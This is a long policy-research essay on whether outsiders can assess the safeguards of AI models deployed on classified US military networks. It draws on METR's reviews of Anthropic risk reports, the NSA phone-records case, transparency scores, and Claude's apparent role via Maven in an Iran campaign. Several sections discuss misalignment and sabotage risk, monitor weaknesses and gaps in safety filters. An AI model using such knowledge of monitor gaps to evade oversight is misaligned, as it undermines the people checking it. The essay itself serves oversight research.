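*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists the evidence that AI safety cases use, including test results, comparisons, expert judgment and operational data such as logs. The middle column of the table contains almost none of this evidence, and most of its entries are a supplier's assertions.

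An alternative to percentages is to count resolved doubts. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes this method, which gives scores such as "three out of seven". OpenAI's claim would score zero out of seven, because even the accuracy of the documents has only partial support. The method avoids invented probabilities, but it doesn't show how much each resolved doubt should raise confidence.

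Much of the missing information could be made public without revealing any analyst's questions. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists questions for companies about the models they use in-house. The questions cover which monitoring tools a company has, how it has tried to defeat them, and what it plans to do when they detect something. Most of these questions would also suit a classified deployment, though the Pentagon could reasonably want to keep the details of failed tests secret.

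### Does a partial evaluation help or mislead?

If public documents can't establish the conclusion, it is fair to ask whether outsiders should evaluate them at all.

One reason to judge safeguards from public documents is that finding a flaw takes much less access than proving there isn't one. Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers bring in outsiders specifically to attack a safety case, because developers have blind spots about their own systems. Some of that work needs no clearance. Critics who had only the February excerpts spotted the gap on purchased data, and OpenAI's amendment addressed it within days. The company presented the amendment as a clarification of its principles, not a correction, but the timing suggests that the criticism helped prompt it.

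Partial disclosure also creates a record. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues argue that outsiders can check a company's later claims against this record and notice when its practice falls short. In the "minimal refusal rates" affair, for example, reporters compared contract papers with OpenAI's public assurances, and OpenAI and the Pentagon then had to explain the difference, even if they did not do so fully.

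The argument against such an evaluation is that it can make weak evidence look stronger than it is. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe an "evidential inversion" in AI safety, where the claims with the greatest consequences are often the hardest to reproduce. Publishing such claims in a respected venue can give them undeserved legitimacy, and an outside review of a classified deployment could do the same. If a review found no contradiction in OpenAI's documents, a busy legislator might remember only that independent experts had looked at the safeguards and found nothing wrong.

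Publishing more documents doesn't necessarily solve this. Vishwarupe and colleagues give the example of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and outside bodies ran their own evaluations, but outsiders still could not reproduce the main safety claims. Vishwarupe and colleagues considered this the most cooperative disclosure they could observe.

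Evaluations can also penalise openness. OpenAI has faced detailed criticism of individual clauses because it published them, while xAI has given critics almost nothing to quote. If evaluators judge only what is public, the most secretive supplier may appear to have the fewest problems. They can avoid this by marking a safeguard as unsupported when there is no public evidence for it. In a table like the one above, xAI would have no support in any row.

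The sceptics are right about conclusions that depend on all seven assumptions, because public documents can't show that someone reads the alerts, however consistent the documents are. But a single contradictory document can refute one of the assumptions, so judging from public documents is worthwhile if evaluators claim only what the evidence supports. From public documents alone, an evaluator can defend the claim that OpenAI has published wording that would bar the Pentagon from deliberately tracking Americans with purchased data, but not the claim that OpenAI's safeguards prevent mass surveillance.

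## How well have judgements from public evidence held up when hidden facts came out?

When outsiders have compared an AI company's public account with what they learned from fuller access, the overall conclusion has usually held up, but the descriptions of particular safeguards have been less reliable. Most of this evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models and has read unredacted versions of several Anthropic reports. Among classified programmes, the best-documented comparison is the US government's bulk collection of telephone records, where the public account was badly wrong.

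### Anthropic's monitoring looked weaker from inside

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, covers the dangers of the company's models up to mid-July. In the section on misalignment, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm as low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The public version is fairly detailed, with the argument split into eight claims and a long appendix on how Anthropic monitors internal use of the models, which covers tests of the monitors and their limitations.

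*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed that section using the internal version, which contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. The three METR researchers saw no other evidence and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions after hearing the company's comments.

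METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. But METR based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and much less on the company's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The withheld examples also led METR to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

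So a reader of the public version could have reached the same verdict as METR while overestimating how well the monitoring works. That is a serious error when judging a classified deployment, where the question is whether the safeguards work. It also affects how long the verdict holds, since a risk that is low only because models have limited capabilities will rise as they improve.

METR's finding has its own limits, because the public can't check the withheld examples and METR read about the monitors but didn't test them. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, since describing what a monitor misses could help someone evade it. That reason applies at least as strongly on a classified network, so the public description of a classified safeguard will probably leave out its failures too.

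### Reviews that supported the public version

Reviewers with fuller access have also confirmed public accounts. Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts of its argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage. METR also questioned employees and asked for further evidence. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR found that the redactions were small, correctly marked and justified. They covered technical details such as how Anthropic filters its training data.

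Only a few of the redactions mattered to METR's assessment, mainly estimates of how much more computation Anthropic had used to train Opus 4 than an earlier model. At METR's suggestion, the public version explained what kind of information was missing. METR agreed that the risk was low but thought Anthropic might be overconfident about how reliable its monitoring was. It based that criticism on Anthropic's reasoning, which an outsider could also have examined.

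METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on the later model Claude Opus 4.6, reached a similar result. Anthropic had redacted five passages, and METR wrote that the hidden information "did not have a large influence" on its conclusions. What Anthropic told METR privately eased some concerns and added to others. An automated scan for training tasks that might reward power-seeking had failed to run on 4% of the tasks, but Anthropic had then done a basic check of those by hand, which reduced METR's concern. Anthropic also admitted to flaws in a test of covert sabotage. These meant the model was probably worse at sabotage than the published score implied, but they also made METR slightly more inclined to expect unnoticed errors in the other experiments.

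Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the AI agents they use internally. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

A May 2026 review (METR, 2026) examined Anthropic's February argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied partly on a small survey of employees, in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone. It agreed only because of later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated research in a key field. This case is harder to classify because a sceptical outsider who read only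 Anthropic's report would have been right to doubt the argument but, in METR's view, would have overestimated the risk.

In the Opus 4.6 review, METR also wrote that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. Outsiders have no such record for a classified deployment, where misuse could occur without their hearing about it.

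### Statements that were true but incomplete

Anthropic's August report also covered how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared the wording of the public and private versions. Anthropic told the public that the speed-up was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

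The public wording was not false, and the gap between 1.97 and two is trivial, but the wording left out the uncertainty. METR had the private report and much other confidential data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A reader who took "not yet" at face value would have had less reason to suspect that.

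METR's own readers then faced the same problem. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers could see where evidence was missing, but they still had to trust METR about what it contained.

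The August report also disclosed a failure in how Anthropic applied its classifiers meant to block help with building biological weapons. The classifiers did not run on conversations with the company's contractors from May 2025, when Anthropic first released models protected by them, until April 2026, The Next Web reported. The headline figure was 133 million chats.

Anyone who tested the public product during those eleven months would presumably have found the filter working. Anthropic had described the classifier, but outsiders did not know that a whole group of users was exempt. Contractors are a smaller and better-known group than the public, so the gap was probably less dangerous than the same gap in the consumer product would have been. But a classified network is also a separate route to the model with its own users, and a filter could be missing there for as long without any public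 test revealing it. Anthropic found and reported this gap, but a supplier that can't see into its customer's network might never find out about one there.

### The telephone records programme

Section 215 of the Patriot Act, passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, let the FBI ask a secret court for an order to obtain "any tangible things", such as business records. After Congress amended it in 2006, the FBI had to show reasonable grounds to believe the things were "relevant to an authorized investigation". In 2011, Todd Hinnen, a senior Justice Department official, gave Congress examples, including hotel, car rental and credit card records. He said the law also supported sensitive intelligence operations, on which the government had briefed members separately.

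On 5 June 2013 the Guardian published a court order, leaked by the contractor Edward Snowden, that required a Verizon subsidiary to give the NSA records of all its customers' calls. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal body with access to classified information, investigated and reported in January 2014. The facts that came out differed greatly from what the public had understood earlier.

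| Question | Public evidence before June 2013 | What the leak and the board's report showed |
|---|---|---|
| Which records? | Things "relevant" to an investigation | Call records in bulk, almost all of them about people under no suspicion |
| Who received them? | The FBI, according to the statute | The NSA |
| Over what period? | The statute seemed to cover records that already existed | New records every day, under orders the court kept renewing |
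| On what scale? | The court approved 212 applications for business records in 2012 | One order could cover millions of customers |

The programme depended on a secret interpretation of the word "relevant". The government argued that the records included terrorists' calls and that analysts could find the connections between them only by searching the whole collection, so the whole collection was relevant. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court accepted this argument in 2006 but did not write an opinion explaining why until August 2013, after the leak. Before then, even someone with all of the court's opinions could not have found its reasoning on this central question.

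Three of the board's five members concluded that Section 215 did not authorise the programme. The records had no link to a specific investigation when the NSA collected them, and the majority thought that calling them all relevant made the word meaningless. The majority also found no basis in the statute for daily deliveries of new records, or for sending them to the NSA. The other two members thought the government's reading of the law was reasonable. In 2015 a federal appeals court in New York agreed with the majority, and Congress ended the bulk programme that year.

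An outsider who read Section 215 carefully in 2012 would probably have concluded that it did not allow the government to collect everyone's call records. The board and the appeals court read the law the same way. But the outsider would have been wrong to infer that the government was not collecting the records, because officials and judges had secretly adopted a different reading. Readers of OpenAI's published clauses are in much the same position, because they cannot tell whether officials interpret those clauses differently in secret.

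Official statements made the public picture less accurate. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered, "No, sir," and then, "Not wittingly." He later called the answer "clearly erroneous". False testimony to Congress can be a crime, but nobody prosecuted him. Wyden sat on the intelligence committee and knew the answer was wrong, but secrecy rules stopped him from saying so in public.

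That is a reason to be careful with sworn or official testimony, which is worth much less when nobody who knows the truth can contradict it. The government could contradict Anthropic's witnesses in court, but Clapper's listeners either did not know the truth or could not reveal it. Testimony about classified filters could easily have the same problem as Clapper's.

Some public evidence turned out to be a better guide than the statute or the government's examples. In May 2006 USA Today, citing anonymous sources, reported that the NSA was building a huge database of Americans' calls, although phone companies disputed parts of the story. In 2011 Wyden warned the Senate, without giving details, that when Americans learned how the government had interpreted the Patriot Act, "they will be stunned and they will be angry". A Justice Department spokesman said Section 215 was "not a secret law". The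 New York Times and the American Civil Liberties Union sued for the interpretation that year, but neither had obtained it when the leak came.

The public picture was still imperfect after the leak. Officials accurately stressed that analysts had searched for fewer than 300 telephone numbers in 2012, but analysts could also examine each number's contacts, the contacts of those contacts, and one further set. If every number had 75 new contacts, one search would reach about 420,000 numbers (75³) at the third step. Critics often assumed that the NSA had nearly every American's call records. In February 2014 the Washington Post reported that it was collecting less than 30% of Americans' call records, partly because it had not kept up with the growth of mobile phones.

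### A surveillance programme that looked better from inside

The board's second investigation, published in July 2014, comes closest to a confirming case among classified programmes. It concerned Section 702 of FISA, which lets the government compel American companies to help with surveillance of foreigners abroad. The first newspaper stories about Prism, one of the programmes under Section 702, reported that the NSA had direct access to the servers of companies such as Google and Facebook. The companies denied it.

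The board found that the government sent companies specific identifiers, such as email addresses, and the companies had to hand over the matching communications. It described the programme as targeted rather than bulk collection and found no sign of deliberate attempts to evade the legal limits. The companies' denials held up better than the early stories. The confirmation was only partial because the programme also collected an unknown number of Americans' communications, and the board recommended tighter rules for searching them.

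Both investigations show that a government can release a good deal about a secret programme once it decides to. Patel (2025) makes this argument about military AI in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, noting that declassified surveillance court rulings had put the public in a much better position to judge whether some programmes were legal. But most of the disclosure about Section 215 came after a leak, seven years after the court first approved the programme.

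### Scores based on public documents

Several research groups have graded AI companies without inside access. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the 16 companies that had signed up to the eight commitments the White House announced in 2023. These included testing models before release, reporting on their limits and protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. The researchers wrote a detailed rubric and gave credit for behaviour that a company had publicly disclosed.

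OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. A zero means the researchers found no public evidence of protection. It is very unlikely that 11 technology companies left some of their most valuable files unprotected, and companies have ordinary reasons not to describe their security in public.

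So the score mostly measures disclosure. When a company has committed to publishing something, such as a report on a model's limits, publishing it fulfils the commitment, so the score is also good evidence of conduct. For security, internal testing or monitoring, the score can be too low or too high, because a company may do the work without disclosing it or describe a safeguard that has a gap. Someone scoring companies in late 2025 would have had good reason to give Anthropic full credit for its biological weapons filters, even though they were not running on its contractors' chats.

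Scores on the *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which grades developers on 100 indicators of openness, can rise substantially without any change in conduct. Between October 2023 and May 2024 the average rose from 37 to 58. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024), who ran the index, attributed much of the rise to the scoring process, during which developers released information on an average of 16.6 indicators that had not been public before. This was a success for an index meant to measure transparency, but the 21-point rise should not be read as a matching improvement in safety.

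Neither project was designed to check its scores against internal records, so it is unknown whether a company that scores well on public documents also has better safeguards. The two are probably connected, because a company with a good monitoring team has more to write about. The connection is likely weaker for suppliers to classified networks, because the customer can forbid disclosure.

### Why these cases give no error rate

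The cases above can't show how often public accounts mislead, because misleading accounts are more likely to attract attention. The telephone programme became famous because it was a scandal. If the leaked order had shown the government following the statute's apparent meaning, few newspapers would have printed it and the board might never have investigated.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that there are 1,000 classified programmes and the public accounts of 100 are misleading. If 20% of the misleading accounts are exposed and 1% of the accurate ones are publicly confirmed, the public learns of 20 misleading accounts and nine accurate ones. About 69% of the known accounts are misleading, although the true rate is 10%. But the public would also learn of 20 misleading accounts and nine accurate ones if 500 accounts were misleading, 4% of those were exposed and 1.8% of the accurate ones were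 confirmed, so nobody could tell from these cases alone whether the true rate is 10% or 50%.

Selection can also hide failures, because somebody has to recognise a problem before it can leak, and AI may make problems harder to recognise. Patel, summarising Ashley Deeks, notes that members of Congress may not know which national security incidents to investigate, because they can't tell what part an AI system played. An analyst who uses a model for unlawful surveillance may leave no single document as plain as the Verizon order.

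METR's reviews are less affected by this, because a review normally begins before anyone knows how it will end. In five of them, METR tested a conclusion in one of Anthropic's risk reports, and each time it agreed that the risk in question was low or very low. Even if the reviews were independent, a true disagreement rate as high as 45% would produce five agreements about one time in 20 (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). They were not independent, because the same organisation examined the same company each time. METR's agreement also doesn't prove that the risk was low, because no catastrophe has tested the estimate and METR worked largely from what Anthropic chose to show it.

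These cases are also a selected sample, because companies decide whether to let a reviewer in, and those with the most to hide have the least reason to agree. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication of the October review, and the public might never have known that the review existed. METR expects different terms in future, now that Anthropic has offered some METR staff standing access. METR's fairly encouraging record therefore comes from organisations that were willing to be checked, and the Pentagon has not volunteered for anything similar with its classified models.

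## Can outsiders detect how the systems are being used?

Outsiders can often detect that the military is using AI models and in which programmes, and sometimes roughly how much. The evidence includes the style of published documents, lists of AI projects, spending records, officials' remarks and leaks to reporters. Outsiders can't tell from this evidence whether a particular use crossed a red line.

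In 1954, the economist Armen Alchian used public share prices to work out that lithium was the secret fusion fuel in the new hydrogen bomb. Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026) recount this in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, for which they looked for a similar clue in government writing.

### AI-written text in government publications

Atkinson and O'Bryan tested 3,068 documents from ten public sources for signs of AI-assisted writing. The four American sources were the Army journal *Military Review*, news from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, news from the White House science office, and AI-related entries in the Federal Register, the government's official daily journal. The six Chinese sources included the internet regulator, the science ministry and the army newspaper, *PLA Daily*. They compared documents from 2021, before ChatGPT's release, with documents from 2024 to April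 2026.

Their detector was Pangram, a commercial program that splits a document into passages, classifies each one, and reports what fraction of the text looks AI-generated. In 2021 the average fraction was near zero for every source. By 2026 it was clearly above zero for four of them: *PLA Daily* (14%), the Chinese internet regulator (13%), the science ministry (11%) and *Military Review* (10%). DARPA scored 8%, but on only 13 documents, so the 95% confidence interval ran from zero to 20%. The averages also don't show how the AI text was spread across documents. *Military Review*'s 10% came from 35 documents, and AI could have written three or four whole articles or a tenth of each one.

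Atkinson and O'Bryan used the 2021 sample to check for false positives, because almost anything Pangram flagged then must have been an error. The highest 2021 average was 1%, for the Chinese regulator. This doesn't show how much AI writing Pangram misses, and people may have started to write more like chatbots since 2021. They chose Pangram because independent evaluations ranked it the strongest commercial detector, though they note that few outsiders have tested it on Chinese. Pangram helped fund the study.

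They warn against confident claims about single documents. Detectors can fail when a writer paraphrases the AI's text or when the type of document is unfamiliar, which could lead to a false accusation. Suppose a detector catches 80% of AI-written documents and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. If AI wrote 50 documents out of 1,000, the detector flags 40 of those and about ten human ones. The total of about 50 matches the true number, but about a fifth of the accused writers didn't use AI.

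The method works only on text that the government publishes, which is a more basic limit for classified deployments. Atkinson and O'Bryan suggest that detection could reveal AI use that official lists omit. It could do so for press releases, but not for the summary that an analyst gives a commander, which nobody publishes. Even when text is published, Pangram doesn't identify which model produced it. The officers and outside researchers who write essays in *Military Review* under their own names could have used private ChatGPT accounts at home.

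### AI inventories

US agencies have to list their AI projects every year. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House budget office (OMB), requires each entry to describe the problem the system is meant to solve and its output, give the start date, name any outside supplier, and state whether the project involves personal information. For deployed high-impact projects, the agency also reports whether it tested the system beforehand and whether anyone reviewed it independently. The 2025 inventory has 3,611 entries from 56 agencies, up from 1,757 entries a year earlier, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026).

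The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt from the AI inventories. Other agencies may leave out AI that forms part of a "national security system", a legal category that includes systems for intelligence work, military command and classified information. GAO, Congress's audit agency, left the Defense Department out of a review of inventories because the department is exempt. According to Atkinson and O'Bryan, a 2023 GAO audit found that some civilian agencies' inventories were also incomplete or inaccurate.

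An inventory can still help outsiders detect domestic surveillance by civilian agencies, because an entry that combines AI with personal data gives reporters something to ask about. OMB lets agencies withhold entries from the public for legal reasons such as secrecy, but not to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment. Extending the system to the Pentagon would reveal less than one might expect, because an entry such as "summarises intelligence reports for analysts" would be accurate whether the reports concerned Iranian ships or American protesters.

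### Contracts, budgets and announcements

Contract records identify the buyer, seller, dates and maximum price. Palantir announced in September 2024 that the Army's research laboratory had hired it to improve the Maven Smart System, in a deal worth up to nearly $100 million over five years, according to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026). Budget decisions show what the Pentagon intends to keep. In a March memo that a reporter saw, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg made Maven a "program of record", which gives it stable funding, as Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported. By then every regional military command was using the system.

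Contract records are poor evidence about the use of a particular model. A contract's maximum price can differ from the amount spent. Claude reached Maven through Palantir, so the value of Palantir's contract doesn't show how much the military used Claude. Palantir could also replace one model with another without visibly changing the contract's price.

Official announcements can be more specific. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that three suppliers' models were available on GenAI.mil, a service meant for more than 3 million military personnel, civilian staff and contractors. But the Pentagon cleared the models there only for unclassified data, so this is not evidence about the classified networks.

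### Claude in the Iran campaign

The war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, is a good test of what outsiders can learn, because officials talked about AI and reporters had sources close to the targeting system.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said on the record that the military used Maven to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*. A Pentagon spokesperson said that classified use of Maven rose 89% from one month to the next. Daily use once reached about 20 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The spokesperson said peak daily use had risen 4,425%, which implies an earlier peak of roughly 440 million tokens.

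Breaking Defense estimated that a heavy AI user goes through up to 250,000 tokens a day. At that rate, it would take 80,000 people to use 20 billion tokens. The true number of users could be far smaller, since automated agents can use many more tokens than a person typing questions. The total also covers all of Maven, not only Claude, and Croxton reported that the Pentagon uses Maven for logistics and budget data too. Outsiders can't tell what share of the tokens related to strikes, and the Pentagon declined to give examples.

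Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, said in March that "advanced AI tools" had cut work from hours or days to seconds. He also said humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. He didn't name a model in the remarks DefenseScoop quoted.

Most of what is known about Claude's part in the US campaign in Iran comes from people who spoke anonymously. The Washington Post's report on Maven and Claude relied on three of them, and The News International's *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026) reprinted part of that report.

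Accounts of what Claude did inside Maven differ. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) says The Wall Street Journal included "target identification" in its list of what Claude did. But The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" and works with Maven to identify points of interest. Defense One described Claude as an add-on that helps Maven's other parts work together, and suggested Maven could run without it. These accounts may all describe the same product. A model that summarises intelligence can influence which building an officer chooses without proposing a target, so "target identification" could refer to a large role or a small one.

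Repetition has made the evidence look stronger than it is, so an outsider who counts articles instead of original sources will be too confident. In August, *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) stated as fact that the military had used Claude through Maven to "generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets" on the first day. It linked to a Post report whose opening gave 1,000 as the number of targets struck and, citing unnamed people, said Maven had helped with the targeting.

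On the first day of the war, a US strike hit a primary school in Minab. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Outsiders learned a lot about the site but not what any software recommended, which satellite images can't show. Amnesty International found from such images that the school had been inside a Revolutionary Guard compound until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016, and Reuters found the school's own website, as Air Force Times reported. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike that killed* (2026) carried an Associated Press reconstruction of the strike in July, when the Pentagon still had not formally released its findings.

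More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March whether it had used Maven to identify the school as a target. That month, former officials and other sources told Albergotti (2026), for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that people were at fault. They said that analysts had missed changes in the satellite images and that the compound had probably been on a target list prepared long before the war. In September, Bloomberg reported a more mixed account from officials familiar with the Pentagon's inquiry. According to Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, the officials cited outdated intelligence, rushed timelines and heavy reliance on AI. EconoTimes wrote that, according to Bloomberg, Maven had recommended the site.

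Both accounts can be true if people failed to update a database and Maven then passed on their mistake. Neither account establishes whether Claude contributed. The inquiry was still unpublished in late October.

Anthropic doesn't seem to know either. In June its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he didn't know what role Claude had played in the strike, but that the use hadn't violated company policy because a human makes the final decision (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*). His uncertainty is consistent with what Anthropic has said in court filings, that it can't see military prompts. He therefore based his judgment about the policy on how the Pentagon says it works in general, not on knowledge of this strike.

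A lack of reports about AI in an operation is weak evidence that the military didn't use it. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes the 2019 raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and US helicopters attacked it. The strike killed two men and maimed a third, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. Few people knew at the time that the military was using Maven there. According to Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties, the US military didn't say publicly that Maven had helped choose the targets of specific strikes until later, after strikes in Iraq.

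### Freedom of information requests

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from a federal agency and sue if it refuses. Its first exemption lets agencies withhold properly classified information. An agency can also refuse to say whether records exist if the answer would itself be classified. A judge may inspect the records privately, but judges usually give substantial weight to an agency's sworn explanation of why disclosure would harm national security.

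Freedom of Information Act requests are more useful for contracts, policies and training material than for prompts or logs. The Intercept's lawsuit, for example, produced contract papers, but the section on oversight of OpenAI's system was blacked out. If logs are on a contractor's servers, a requester may also have to prove that the agency controls them, because the act covers only agency records.

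Official statements also help requesters, because once an official has publicly disclosed specific information, an agency generally can't withhold the same information as classified. A leak, such as an anonymous account of Claude's work, wouldn't have this effect. A requester could cite the spokesperson's figure of 20 billion tokens when asking for Maven's daily totals, but courts require a close match and might not extend the disclosure to other days.

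The presidential order on classification forbids officials from classifying information to conceal a violation of law. But a requester who suspects officials of doing so has to persuade a judge without seeing the records.

### Why the traces can't show a crossed red line

Public sources on the Iran campaign show fairly clearly that the military used AI in its targeting work, that it did so through Maven on classified networks, and that use rose steeply during the war. They don't record the details needed to tell whether this use crossed a red line, such as what an analyst asked for and how carefully an officer checked the answer.

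For the red line on autonomous weapons, the public knows the number of targets but not how many people reviewed them or what the reviewers looked at. Fifty officers working in parallel around the clock could have given each target 72 minutes of one person's attention, even though a thousand targets in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds, sounds too fast for human judgment. Five officers could have given each target about seven minutes. Analysts had probably also examined many of the targets before the war.

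Surveillance would be even harder to spot. If tracking one American took ten requests of 2,000 tokens each, it would use 20,000 tokens, a millionth of Maven's reported daily peak. That is too little to show up in usage totals, so the public would probably learn of it only from a participant or someone with access to the logs.

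## Which cleared overseers exist now, and what can they see?

At least seven kinds of cleared overseer can lawfully examine records of the government's classified AI use. Together they have the authority to obtain full contracts, filter settings and any logs that exist. But no law gives any of them the specific job of checking whether a supplier's red lines are being followed, and several have lost members, staff or duties since January 2025.

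| Overseer | Legal access | Power to compel | Technical staff | Duty to publish | Changes since 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional committees | Broad for members; staff need clearances | Subpoena, usually controlled by the majority | Few | None | Gained AI reports under the FY2026 defence act |
| Pentagon inspector general | Nearly all department records, but the secretary can block some inquiries | Subpoenas to companies | Auditors and some data specialists | Twice-yearly reports | The president dismissed its head in January 2025 |
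| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Broad, but weaker for intelligence | Can sue agencies and subpoena some company records | A science and technology team | Reports to Congress, mostly public | Its head's 15-year term ended in December 2025 |
| Pentagon operational test office | Test data and related records | Must approve test plans for programmes it oversees | Test specialists | Annual report | Secretary Hegseth ordered its staff cut by about half in May 2025 |
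| Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court | What the government submits or the judges request | Can refuse or restrict surveillance | Small legal staff; can appoint technical advisers | The government must review significant opinions for release | One of the main laws it applies was up for renewal in 2026 |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Executive records on counterterrorism | Must ask the attorney general to subpoena outsiders | Small staff | Public reports, as far as secrecy allows | Lost its quorum in early 2025 |
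| Agencies' civil liberties offices | Their own agency's records | None over outsiders | Mostly lawyers and privacy specialists | Regular reports to Congress | Lost AI duties in June 2026 |

### Congress and its auditors

Members of Congress are entitled to classified information by their office and don't need security clearances, but their staff do. By law, the president must keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including illegal ones. The armed services committees oversee most of the Pentagon's other work. An intelligence analyst's unlawful search and a badly checked target list could therefore go to different committees, even if both involved the same model.

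A committee can subpoena officials, companies and documents, but the majority party usually controls that power, and a court fight with the executive can outlast a two-year Congress. Congress can often get documents more quickly by withholding a programme's money until they arrive. Committees have no duty to publish what they learn, and a member who knows of a problem may have to keep quiet, as Senator Wyden did about the telephone records.

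In 2025, Patel suggested that Congress might have little interest in this work because both parties see AI as the key to competing with China. There are signs that this is changing. In *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, Field (2026) interpreted both chambers' drafts of the next defence act as efforts to check the Pentagon's policy power, after disputes over the Iran war and the firing of senior officers.

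GAO audits agencies for Congress, and a committee's senior minority member can request an audit without the chair's agreement, which is useful when the majority doesn't want to investigate. GAO has technical staff and published a framework for auditing AI systems in 2021. Its access is weakest in intelligence, because it can't sue for records of activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence.

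### The inspector general and the test office

Of the seven overseers, the Pentagon's inspector general is probably best placed to investigate a breach of a red line on a military network. The office can read the department's records and subpoena documents from companies, so it could seek logs from Palantir or Amazon as well as from the unit involved. The defence secretary can stop an inquiry that requires access to operational plans or intelligence if he decides this is necessary for national security. The inspector general must then tell Congress within 30 days, and the secretary must explain his reasons.

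In 2022 the office published an evaluation of Project Maven, the programme behind the Maven Smart System, but it examined how officials managed the contracts. An inspector general also normally measures conduct against law, regulation and department policy. Under an any-lawful-use clause, a lawful use that crosses a supplier's red line might therefore not count as a violation, though a breach of the surveillance wording in OpenAI's contract probably would.

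The larger doubt is whether these overseers are independent. President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others in January 2025. A federal judge found the dismissals unlawful that September but didn't reinstate anyone. *Key oversight and federal workforce nominees confirmed by Senate* (Newhouse, 2026) reported that senators had filled several oversight posts in August, some at agencies the administration had shrunk or otherwise weakened. Filling a post restores the office's ability to act, but a new inspector general whose predecessor was dismissed may be less willing to challenge the administration.

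The operational test office checks whether weapons and other major systems work under realistic conditions. It could find out whether a filter fails when the network is busy, or whether officers can tell a good target recommendation from a bad one. It would not normally examine who used the system last month, or for what. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office cut from 94 people to 46, and it is unclear how many work there now. A text of the next defence act dated 8 December, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), has a section on the office's deputy directors and the availability of its annual reports.

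### The privacy board and the civil liberties offices

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board produced the public accounts of the telephone records programme and of Section 702, the surveillance of foreigners abroad. Travis LeBlanc, a former member, told Hendrix in *Watching the Watchers* that the board has five seats and needs three members to do business. In early 2025 the president removed LeBlanc and Edward Felten, a computer scientist, and the chair left as planned. According to The Record, the one remaining member could not open or close projects, though staff could continue work the board had already approved.

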